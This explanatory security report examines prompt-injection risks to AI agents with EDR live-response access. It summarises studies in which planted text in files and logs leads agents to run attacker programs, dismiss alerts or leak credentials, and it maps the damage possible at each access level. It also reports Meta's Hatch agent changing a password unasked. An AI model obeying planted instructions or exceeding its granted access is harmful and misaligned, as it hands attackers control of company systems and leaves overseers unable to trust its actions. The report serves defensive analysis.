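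The attack on Stryker, a medical equipment maker, was much larger. On March 11, 2026, employees in several countries found that their computers and phones had been erased. That day, Krebs on Security (2026) quoted an anonymous source who said the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune to send a remote wipe command. Intune is a service for configuring company devices, and administrators normally use its wipe command on a lost phone or an old laptop.

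Later evidence supports this account. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded to the attack with an alert about attackers misusing legitimate endpoint management software, and told organisations to secure Intune in particular. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert. A source cited in a BleepingComputer report, reposted by Fixed Intel, said the attackers had taken over an administrator's account and created a new one with the highest level of access.

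In its *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker first reported no malware, but on March 23 it announced that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker added that the file couldn't spread. Such a file is unlikely to have erased devices around the world, so its discovery doesn't contradict the reports about Intune.

The number of devices is less certain. Handala, a group linked to Iranian intelligence, claimed responsibility and put the number at more than 200,000, but it had reason to exaggerate. BleepingComputer's source put it at nearly 80,000 in three hours. Cybersecurity Dive later reported only that the attackers had wiped thousands.

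Intune is a device-management platform, so its wipe command is different from live response in an EDR product. If the figure of 80,000 is correct, Intune wiped an average of about 440 devices a minute. Defender's live-response API, at ten calls a minute, would need more than five days to reach 80,000 devices.

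## How could an attacker take over an agent that is investigating a machine?

The attackers who erased Stryker's devices reportedly took over an administrator's account first. An attacker targeting an investigation agent could plant text for it to read instead of stealing an account. An agent with live response reads a lot of text from machines that attackers may already control.

Researchers have hijacked comparable agents in experiments, including some agents running on models released in 2026. The attacks succeeded between 0% and 86% of the time, depending on the model, its instructions and its tools. None of the experiments used an EDR agent with live response, so the results apply only partly to such agents.

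### What live response adds to the agent's reading

An attacker can already put some text into telemetry, but the sensor restricts which events are recorded and in what form. Live response removes most of that restriction, because the agent can open whole files and a script can return anything it finds on the machine.

How much text an attacker can get in front of the agent depends on the command the agent runs. A file hash has a fixed length and format, so it can't contain a sentence. A process list shows program names, which the attacker may have chosen but are usually short. A settings file, like the one the agent opened on the accounts department's laptop, can hold pages of instructions.

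An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop could also alter the files and programs that a responder's script relies on. Part of the script's output would then be text the attacker wrote. The agent would receive it over the EDR platform's secure connection, which identifies the machine the text came from but not who wrote it.

An attacker who controls a machine can probably also get the agent to investigate it. Suspicious activity triggers an investigation, and the attacker can easily cause some.

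### From planted text to a tool call

Suppose an attacker puts text in a settings file, hoping the agent will run a script on a server. For the attack to work, the agent has to open the file, which puts the planted text in the model's input next to the alert and the administrator's instructions. The model has to treat that text as a reason to act, when it should treat it as evidence of an attack. It then has to produce a tool call that names the server and the script, and the agent's credential and the server's response policy have to allow that call.

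The attack fails if any of these steps fails. It is hard to predict whether the model will act on the text, but an administrator can look up which calls the credential allows.

Defender has a feature meant to catch injections before the agent acts on them. According to Microsoft, it scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool response. It supports two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, but no EDR investigation agents.

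A planted instruction can also help an attacker without making the agent call a powerful tool. If it leads the agent to judge an attack harmless, the agent may close the alert, which gives the attacker more time.

### Coding agents that ran an attacker's program

The closest experiment with recent models tested agents that write and review software. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published it in the 2026 brief *Friendly Fire*. Its researchers added their own files, including a disguised harmful program, to a copy of geopy, a free software library for looking up places on a map. They then asked each agent to test the library's security.

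The attack was tested on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran in a mode where a classifier decides which commands are safe enough to run without the user's approval. With all four models, the agent judged the attacker's program to be part of the security check and ran it without the user's approval.

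The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither model found it.

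Cruder attacks are less effective. AI Now mentions that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, added an instruction for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

AI Now reports that its attack worked repeatedly but gives no success rate. In the brief, AI Now argues against the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence, so it had a reason to look for a failure. The failure is still real, and AI Now has published a harmless version of the files so that others can reproduce it.

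An EDR agent that can run scripts is in a similar position, since it also examines untrusted files with a tool that can start programs. Claude Code ran the program on the user's computer, which gave the attacker a new machine, but an investigation agent would run it on the suspicious laptop, where the attacker may already be running programs. The attacker could still gain higher privileges there, because Defender runs live-response scripts as Local System. They could reach a different machine only if the planted text changed the agent's target as well as its action, which *Friendly Fire* didn't test.

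### Flaws in the software around the model

Sometimes an attacker only needs the model to make an ordinary tool call, because the software that carries out the call has a flaw. In May 2026, Microsoft described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its free toolkit for building agents.

One vulnerability affected the Python version of the toolkit. If an agent used a particular search feature with its default settings, an attacker who could influence the agent's input could run code on the computer hosting it. Microsoft demonstrated this on an agent it had built to find hotels, using a single prompt to open the host computer's calculator program. This is a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run harmful code.

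The other flaw was in the .NET version, whose developers had accidentally made a file-transfer function available to the model. An attacker could use it to move a program out of an isolated test environment and onto the host computer, where it would start the next time somebody signed in. A related weakness let the model copy sensitive files from the host into that environment. Microsoft has fixed the flaws in version 1.39.4 or later for Python and version 1.71.0 or later for .NET.

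These flaws would affect an EDR agent only if its developers had used an old version of Semantic Kernel, but other software could have similar flaws. The hotel agent's tool was only supposed to search a list, so an administrator checking its permissions would have seen nothing alarming. An EDR agent with read-only tools could have a similar weakness, which would put at risk the computer that runs the agent and may store its credential.

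Commercial developers make mistakes of this kind too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests from 2025 in which a team from IBM Research attacked proprietary agents with permission.

One agent read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Anyone allowed to file a report could plant instructions in it, and the agent read the report once the project's owner applied a label asking for help. Testers could hide the instructions from the owner while the agent still read them, so requiring the owner to apply the label gave little protection. The testers were able to alter the fixes that the agent proposed. They also ran their own code on the platform that hosted the agent, and from there they could reach stored copies of other projects.

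Of these experiments, this one is structured most like an EDR investigation, because an outsider writes something, a trusted employee asks the agent to look at it, and the agent has a tool for running commands. It differs in that the agent used open-source models from 2025 or earlier, and the testers worked in an isolated copy of the system with access to its source code. They believed a determined attacker could have succeeded without the code.

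Two of their observations apply directly to live response. When a bug report contradicted the project's actual code, the agent often treated the report as correct. An investigation agent could make the same mistake if a file on a laptop contradicted the telemetry. The company's monitoring also failed to flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. Commands from an EDR platform also come from a trusted service.

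The other test was of a platform on which customers build their own agents. The attacker was a customer openly giving the agent instructions, so the test provides little evidence about planted text. But when the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the host, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but still ran it. Opus 4.8 did much the same in *Friendly Fire*.

### Instructions planted in logs

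An attacker can put text in a company's security logs without breaking in. Servers record the web addresses that visitors request and the user names they try, so someone without an account can write some of the text that an investigation agent will read.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well this works on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each test, they gave it artificial logs, including 120 malicious ones that all contained planted text. The model had no tools. Depending on the test, it labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response.

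Telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it label a malicious log as benign. False claims of authority did so for 68% of the logs without defences and 15% to 33% with them. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Without defences, one kind of attack succeeded in 96% of them, usually by making the model leave out or play down the malicious activity in the logs. The average success rate across all kinds of attack and task was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence.

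These figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave, and such results seem to go out of date quickly. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published results predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling test, but the real model never obeyed one. The finding that an attacker can profit from a wrong conclusion alone probably still applies to current models. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, includes "unsafe security dismissal" among its risks and plants text in alerts, firewall logs and security logs.

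In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems, with permission to run commands and fix what they found. Shah planted 32 different instructions in logs and error reports and ran each five times, for 160 trials per model. Shah also ran ten harmless reports five times each to see what the models did without an attack. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

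| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
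| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, ran planted commands that would have let an attacker execute code of their choice.

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, and it recognised the injection in 115 of its 160 trials. But it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials, compared with none when the reports were harmless, so the planted text seems to have influenced it even though it didn't obey. The results for Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless reports as on malicious ones, which suggests that much of its risky behaviour had nothing to do with the attack.

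The operator's instructions to the model made a large difference. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to make repairs, seven of them ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%.

*LogJack* is good evidence about an EDR agent that can run any script on its own initiative. It overstates the danger for an agent limited to a few fixed commands, as Shah acknowledges, because his tools accepted any command. He tested the models in April 2026, when several were already old, and he didn't test any agent that a company was using.

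*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested conditions closer to live response by planting text in command output and files. In one published run, the agent exposed cloud credentials after a false notice about a security audit appeared in a command's output. In another, Sonnet 4.6 read a file containing an instruction to open remote access to a machine, identified the instruction as a security violation and continued its original task. The researchers chose these runs to illustrate different outcomes, so the runs don't show how common each outcome is.

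### How often attacks succeed against newer models

AI developers publish injection rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the rate for attacks on coding tasks was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker revises the text based on how the model responds, and the testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

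The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on where the injected text appears. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated software through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Live-response output arrives through a tool, so chat results would understate the risk to an EDR agent.

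A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the published rates, treating each as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
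|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% (Fable 5, coding) | 4% | 34% | 56% |
| 2.09% (Opus 4.8, coding) | 19% | 88% | 99% |
| 17.8% (Opus 4.6, graphical interface) | 86% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate how quickly repeated attacks succeed. Against Opus 4.6, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them, but the formula predicts more than 78.6% after only ten attempts. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and when one version of a text fails against a model, similar versions often fail too. In the most extreme case, an average of 0.41% could come from 244 scenarios, with the attack always working in one and never in the other 243, so repeating it would achieve nothing. The table is therefore more useful as a warning about small percentages than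 as a forecast.

An attacker who plants text on a laptop also has a harder job than the attacker in these tests, because they usually can't see the agent's reasoning or find out why an attempt failed. A failed attempt may expose them, since the agent may report the planted text to an analyst.

But attackers can practise elsewhere. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could have refined the injection on a project of their own. Somebody with access to a security vendor's agent could do the same. A criminal can also make 200 attempts by sending the same program to 200 companies. If all the companies used the same model, the results would be closely linked, and an injection that worked at one would probably work at many.

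### The claim about 90 organisations

In February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations by "injecting malicious prompts". The underlying case, described in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), is rather different from the wave of hijacked agents that the announcement suggests.

In August 2025, an unidentified attacker uploaded harmful versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, to a public site where developers download software. The harmful code searched the developer's computer for AI command-line tools, such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code, though an AI tool may not have followed the attacker's instructions in every case.

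The order of events was also the reverse of indirect prompt injection. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the harmful script ran as soon as a developer installed the package, and only then looked for AI tools to prompt. The attacker could already run code on the machine and used the AI for convenience. An attacker hijacking an investigation agent would start with text and use the agent to run code.

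The tools that CrowdStrike and Okta name are assistants that developers had installed on their own computers, not EDR agents. The case still shows that criminals look for AI tools that already have access to something valuable, and an EDR agent's access could be worth far more than a developer's.

CrowdStrike's report also describes a case closer to security work, in which attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts incoming messages and get the email past it. CrowdStrike adds that such techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale. The attackers wanted the system to reach a wrong verdict, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention any access to live response.

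Coding agents may have fared worse. AI Now cites a June 2026 report by the security company Tenet. According to its title, one fake bug report hijacked the agent of a $250 billion company and then more than 100 others.

No public case appears to show an attacker hijacking an agent that has live-response access in production. Perhaps few companies have given agents this access yet. A victim also might not recognise the attack, because the EDR platform would record only permitted commands from a valid credential.

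## What could a hijacked agent do with each level of access?

There is no public case to examine, so the best guide to the possible damage is what the platforms allow an agent to do. Suppose an attacker has a program running on an accounts clerk's laptop at the haulage company with 5,000 machines, with the clerk's rights but not an administrator's. The attacker can already read and copy the clerk's files and use the clerk's saved logins, so hijacking an agent that could do only these things would gain the attacker nothing.

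*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares what a confused deputy can reach with what the person giving it commands can reach. The same comparison works for a hijacked agent, where the important access is anything the agent can reach that the clerk's laptop can't.

The attacker also has to receive whatever the agent finds, because a password in the model's input doesn't automatically go anywhere else.

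| Level of access | Documented product behaviour | Worst plausible effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Read one machine | Commands show files, processes and the registry | The team closes the alert and the attacker stays |
| Read other machines | The program names the machine in each request | A server's password reaches the attacker |
| Retrieve files or memory | Copies go to the vendor's cloud | An intruder in the security platform collects them |
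| Change files and processes | Commands delete files and stop programs | An essential server stops working |
| Run a stored script | The caller can supply arguments | A safe script acts on the wrong account or folder |
| Run a script the agent writes | Falcon accepts script text; Defender needs it in the library first | The attacker takes full control of the machine |
| Run it on many machines | Falcon sends one command to a whole batch | The company loses most of its computers |
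| Change the policy | A separate permission controls the switches | Responders lose live response during an attack |

### Reading the laptop, then other machines

Read access adds little on the clerk's laptop. It may let the agent open other users' files, but the attacker would probably benefit more from a wrong verdict. In the test where Pandey and Bhujang corrupted summaries most often, GPT-4o-mini rarely labelled an attack benign, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. When asked to recommend a response, the undefended model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation for 39% of the malicious logs.

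At the haulage company, the result would be one more closed alert. Falcon would record the session and its commands, but they would look like an ordinary investigation.

The clerk has no access to the files on a payroll server, but the agent could use CrowdStrike's read-only tools to display them and query the server's registry.

Read-only access can expose passwords because software that logs in by itself has to keep its password or key somewhere. Suppose a server's nightly backup program keeps its database password in a settings file. If the agent prints that file, nothing on the server changes, but the password enters the model's input, and probably also the log of the agent's work and any report that quotes the file.

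The attacker still needs a way to get the password. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes agents that read instructions in web content and then leak data through their own network requests. An investigation agent that can fetch web addresses could leak a password in the same way. The agent might also expose the password by adding its findings to a help-desk ticket that the clerk can open, because an attacker who controls the clerk's account could read the ticket too. Without any such route, the password stays inside the company, though the security team should still change it.

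Host groups and response policies limit which machines the agent can read. The audit records are also more useful here, because they would show a session on a server that had no alert.

### Copying files and memory into another system

Retrieving a file creates a copy that the original file permissions don't protect. Perhaps four people at the haulage company can open the payroll file on its server. If CrowdStrike retrieves that file, it sends a copy through its own cloud, and a program with the right permission can download the copy using the session and the file's hash. The company then has to protect the same data in two systems.

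An attacker needs access to Falcon to use the copy directly, but attackers do get into security platforms. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* reports that Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, saw Scattered Spider gain unauthorised access to several business applications, including CrowdStrike.

Attackers also search data from one system for ways into others. *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a campaign in which attackers exported data from customer databases connected to Drift, a marketing tool, and searched it for passwords and API keys. Files that an agent had retrieved from servers may also contain such credentials, so attackers would have reason to search them too.

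Memory can be more sensitive than any single file because programs often hold passwords and keys there in usable form. In Falcon, an administrator can allow file retrieval without allowing memory dumps.

Retrieving a file normally leaves a command in the audit record and a copy of the file attached to the session. But CrowdStrike also lets a program delete that copy. The record of the command would probably survive, though the security team might no longer be able to check what the file contained.

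### Changing files and stopping programs

An agent that can change a machine can do harm without sending the attacker anything. On the clerk's laptop, it could delete evidence of the break-in. On a server, it could stop the program that gives the company's drivers their routes, or delete its files. Lorries would wait at the depot until somebody repaired the server.

Falcon's WRITE scope and Defender's advanced level both allow this.

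Permission to make changes can also let an agent run programs. Windows starts some programs because the registry lists them, so an agent that can edit the registry may be able to start a program already on the machine. Withholding scripts from such an agent doesn't fully prevent it from running code.

Most of this damage can be repaired, though repairs won't make up for deliveries that drivers have already missed. Defender can undo some changes on Windows, and the company can restore deleted files if it has backups. Both platforms record the commands, so the security team can usually work out what to repair.

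### Stored scripts and the values they receive

An agent that can only run stored scripts is limited to code that a person wrote, or at least had a chance to review. If a script only collects event logs and takes no parameters, a hijacked agent can run it on the wrong machine or at the wrong time, but can't make it do anything else.

Many scripts take arguments, which are values the caller supplies, such as a folder or an account name. For example, Axonius' *Microsoft Defender ATP*, a guide to connecting Axonius's device-management software to Defender, describes one box for the script's name and another for any arguments. An attacker who influences those arguments can change what an approved script does.

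A capability gate controls which tools an agent can use, but not whether it may use them with a particular account number or amount of money. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three sets of software for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. It finds that none of them checks by default whether the agent is allowed to use a tool with those particular values.

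In a test, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected a mock shop's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the call because the account number was in a valid format. The test used no live model, so it shows what the software does after an agent is hijacked but doesn't measure how often hijacking succeeds.

The haulage company might have a script that disables the accounts of people who have left. A hijacked agent could give it the name of the finance director's account, or of the account that runs the nightly backups, and the script would disable that account as designed. CrowdStrike's record of a stored script can include a description of the inputs that a workflow may pass to it, but a rule that the input must be an account name would accept both names.

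Script records make misuse easier to find. Microsoft's command log includes the full command line, and Falcon counts each script's attempted and successful runs. A reviewer who looks only at script names would still miss a harmful value passed to a script.

### Scripts that the agent writes

An agent that can write its own scripts can do anything that the account running them can do, which on a Windows machine with Defender is almost everything. Stored scripts limit the agent to what their code allows, even if the parameters are badly chosen.

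Scripts are also harder to review when an agent writes them during an investigation. A colleague can check a stored script carefully in advance, then use its hash to detect later changes. An agent's new script has no approved version to compare it with, so someone has to read it during the investigation, which delays the work. The model may also have just read the attacker's file, which could have influenced the script it wrote.

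On the clerk's laptop, such a script could turn the attacker's limited access into full control. If the laptop can connect to the internet, the script could also send data straight to the attacker, who would then not need a help-desk ticket or another tool. On a domain controller, it could create an administrator for the whole Windows network. A human-written script did this in the March 2023 tests.

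Falcon can take the script's text in the command itself, while Defender requires the script to be in its library first. Falcon's custom-script switch and Defender's signature check can block some of these scripts. If one runs, telemetry may show which programs it started. An attacker with full control could tamper with records on the machine, but probably not with those already in the vendor's cloud.

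### One command on many machines

Even the lower levels of access are more dangerous when an agent can reach many machines. An agent without script access could use a Falcon batch session to collect one program's settings file from hundreds of servers, along with any passwords the files contain.

If a hijacked agent can run scripts, the haulage company could lose most of its computers within minutes through Falcon, or within hours through Defender's API. The company can probably restore one server from a backup in a day, but 20 technicians who each rebuild ten machines a day would need 25 working days to rebuild 5,000. Recovery could take longer if the backup server is among the machines lost.

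According to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, the attackers used Intune to wipe Stryker's devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, which was 1 to 4 a.m. at its Michigan headquarters. The thousands of wipe commands were presumably logged, but logs can't help stop an attack if nobody reads them until morning.

### Changing the limits themselves

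A hijacked agent with the "Response Policies: WRITE" scope could lift restrictions on its own actions, perhaps by turning RTR back on for the haulage company's domain controllers.

The agent could also turn off RTR across the company during an attack, which could prevent human responders from connecting to the affected machines. It could do this without permission to open a session itself.

Microsoft divides these powers differently. Only Defender's built-in administrator role can manage the portal's system settings, which Microsoft says include advanced settings, roles and device groups. A custom role with permission to manage security settings can hide alerts or remove devices from the service. A program can also remove devices if it has the application permission that D3 Security lists as `Machine.Offboard`. An agent with any of these powers could weaken the company's defences without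 using live response.

These changes are rare in normal work, so they should be easy to notice if someone monitors them. After the Stryker attack, CISA advised organisations to require a second administrator to approve role changes, configuration changes and device wipes.

### What makes the attacker's job harder

To cause the worst effects, an attacker whose injection succeeds must also get the agent to choose a harmful action and a suitable machine, usually without seeing how the agent responds.

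*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that gave attackers much better conditions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They could see the conversation before the attack, knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and received immediate feedback. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because real attackers usually know less.

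An attacker can work around not knowing the agent's tools. According to *Silent Egress*, an attacker can describe the desired result in ordinary language and let the model work out the request. CrowdStrike also publishes the names and descriptions of its agent tools. Choosing a valuable machine is harder, because an attacker on the clerk's laptop may not know what the company's servers are called. The agent could look up the names, but this adds a step that might fail.

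The attacker also usually can't know when the agent will investigate an alert they caused, or whether a person will investigate it instead. Stryker's attackers, by contrast, could act in the middle of the night because they controlled an administrator's account. But an agent may work all night while its human supervisors are asleep.

The model may also refuse. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic gives average attack success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in outside content when tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which company's models are safer.

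Cheaper models may be easier to hijack. Mellafe Zuvic reports that 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. A company with thousands of alerts a day has a financial reason to use a cheaper model. The planted text in the trials presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, and an instruction to run a script might not look unusual during a security investigation.

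Session logs could expose the attacker if someone reviews them. To succeed in the competition, an attack generally had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues note that people often can't inspect a full history of tool calls because it is too long and complicated. A program that checks the EDR platform's records could still detect a session on an unrelated server. The risk of detection would deter an attacker who hoped to stay hidden for months, but perhaps not one who only wanted to erase the machines.

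These handicaps matter least for a false verdict, because the agent can give one without a second machine, a powerful tool or a way to send data out. A false verdict is therefore probably the most likely harm from a hijacked agent, and fleet-wide destruction one of the least likely.

### Mistakes with the same powers

An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. In *The agent was told to take the keys* (2026), Churchill relays a report by The Information about Hatch, an agent that Meta was testing internally. A Meta employee connected a Gmail account to Hatch and later found that it had changed the password on one of their accounts without being asked. In another test, the agent moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of making the requested booking.

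Hatch isn't a security agent, but an investigation agent could make similar mistakes. It might delete the clerk's document converter because it mistakes the program for malware, or run a cleanup script on the wrong server. An agent that handled 1,000 alerts a day and wrongly deleted something in one of every 1,000 would do so about once a day. Unlike a mistaken agent, which has no reason to choose a domain controller or conceal what it did, a hijacked one may do both because the attacker has chosen its goal.

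If the agent simply made a mistake, the security team may only need to repair the affected machine and correct the cause. If planted text caused the action, the team also has to find out what else the agent read and did, and remove the attacker from the clerk's laptop. The team needs the agent's own record of what it read to tell the two cases apart.

An agent without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong one, whether an attacker misled it or it misread the evidence. Defences against prompt injection address only the first case.

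## What does CrowdStrike let AI agents run on endpoints?

By default, CrowdStrike's own agents don't have permission to change a machine. Charlotte AI, the company's AI system for security teams, takes no automated response actions unless a customer sets them up. The live-response tools in CrowdStrike's MCP server for other agents can run only a few read-only commands. But these limits don't cover everything an agent can access in Falcon, because other tools can start workflows and edit policies.

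### Charlotte AI's defaults

Charlotte AI includes prebuilt agents for jobs such as sorting alerts and analysing malware. There were twelve in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (2026). By default, they produce only information, summaries and recommendations. CrowdStrike says any action affecting a customer's environment requires explicit configuration and approval by an authorised member of the security team. That person may need to approve an action only once, when setting it up, because customers can then let it run without further approval.

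One prebuilt agent gives each detection a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation. It changes nothing on the machine, but a customer can build a workflow that closes alerts based on the verdict. CrowdStrike reports that the agent agrees with its expert analysts more than 98% of the time. At a company with 1,000 detections a day, that could mean up to 20 daily verdicts the experts would reject. CrowdStrike doesn't say how the figure changes when an attacker has planted text to mislead the agent.

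On September 2, 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that customers set the autonomy level of each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. Its investigation agents deliver a verdict and "staged response actions", which seem to wait for an analyst's decision.

The same release describes a memory that all the agents share: "What one agent learns, they all know." This could save a lot of repeated work. For example, if one agent finds that the accounts department's document converter is harmless, the next wouldn't have to investigate it again.

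A shared memory could also spread the effects of a successful injection. If planted text on one laptop leads an agent to conclude that the attacker's program is an approved tool, and the agent stores that conclusion, agents investigating other machines might start from the same mistake. No public case shows this happening in Falcon, but the release doesn't explain what agents may write to the memory or how a customer can correct it. The release says the memory persists across "every agent, investigation, and tenant", but doesn't make clear whether anything passes from one customer to another. CrowdStrike also warns that the release discusses unreleased features, so customers may not have all of this yet.

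### Can a custom agent run RTR scripts?

Customers who want an agent to do more can build one in AgentWorks, a part of Charlotte AI that requires no programming. They describe the agent's job, choose its model and list the actions it may take. CrowdStrike's *Build your AI security workforce* gives automated response as one use of these agents.

CrowdStrike doesn't say on its public pages whether a customer can give an AgentWorks agent RTR as a tool. Yovanovich reports in *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks* that an agent can have almost 80 tools, but doesn't list them. CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC* describes a manufacturer whose agents automatically generate remediation scripts, but doesn't say whether the agents run them.

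Customers can get much the same result with a workflow. CrowdStrike's workflows can call an AgentWorks agent and can also include an action named "Run RTR script". A customer who puts both in one workflow can have the script run whenever the agent returns a verdict of malicious. The agent's verdict then determines whether the script runs, even though the agent has no script tool. Yovanovich built a workflow with this structure that closed or escalated tickets instead of running scripts.

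AgentWorks agents can also use tools from outside Falcon through MCP. If one of those tools runs RTR commands, the agent can use RTR that way.

### How AgentWorks approvals work

For each action, the customer decides whether the agent can proceed alone or has to wait for a person. The same rules apply when an outside agent starts an AgentWorks agent through CrowdStrike's MCP server, which requires a credential with the scope "Charlotte AI Agent Definition: WRITE". When the AgentWorks agent reaches a tool that requires approval, the run pauses and the outside agent receives the status `waiting_for_tool_approval`.

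CrowdStrike's *AgentWorks*, the reference page for these functions, states that the server doesn't support approval, so the outside agent can't approve the tool and can only check whether the run has continued. This is a good design because a hijacked agent can't approve its own request, but it protects only actions for which the customer chose to require approval.

The outside agent can also choose which version of an AgentWorks agent to run, including one that the customer hasn't published. If a team abandoned an early version because it had too many tools, that version may still be available. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether old versions keep their old approval settings.

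Yovanovich also found that after a change to the format of an agent's input or output, existing workflows kept using the version from before the change. They didn't receive later updates to the agent's instructions or tools, and the console didn't show that anything was wrong. One workflow was still using a version from July 22, which had a different list of tools from the current one. A team that removes a risky tool from an agent could therefore leave an older workflow using it. Creating a new workflow solves the problem. Yovanovich says CrowdStrike may have documented this behaviour somewhere.

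CrowdStrike describes AgentWorks agents as bounded in what they can do. In Yovanovich's tests, the customer's list of tools set that boundary, but the model had a lot of freedom within it. During the most expensive run, the agent speculatively widened its search to two neighbouring machines. It was working in a parent account with many tenants under it, and the platform relied on the model to keep each tenant's data separate. The model did so every time Yovanovich checked.

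AgentWorks traces include the content of each request to the model and each response, which RTR's audit log lacks. An investigator can use them to see what the agent had read before it acted. The search tool can filter traces by start time only for the last 90 days.

### Five commands on one machine

CrowdStrike published falcon-mcp, a free MCP server that customers run themselves, for agents built outside Falcon. Each session in its RTR module covers one machine, and CrowdStrike lists only five commands for the module: `ls` lists files, `ps` lists processes, `cat` prints a file, `filehash` hashes a file, and `reg` queries the registry.

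The module has no administrator or remediation commands. It also lacks some commands covered by the API scope it uses, "Real time response: READ", such as printing environment variables, and it doesn't offer the API's batch sessions on many machines. In the investigation of the accounts department's laptop, an agent using this module could have read the settings file, but not fetched a copy of the suspicious program or run the clean-up script.

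An agent can still work through a fleet one machine at a time, and the module lets it queue a session for an offline machine.

The credential may also permit more than the tools do. One function only lists details of files already retrieved during a session, but it requires the "Real time response: WRITE" scope. For every function in the module to work, an administrator has to grant that scope, which also covers retrieving files, deleting them and running public scripts.

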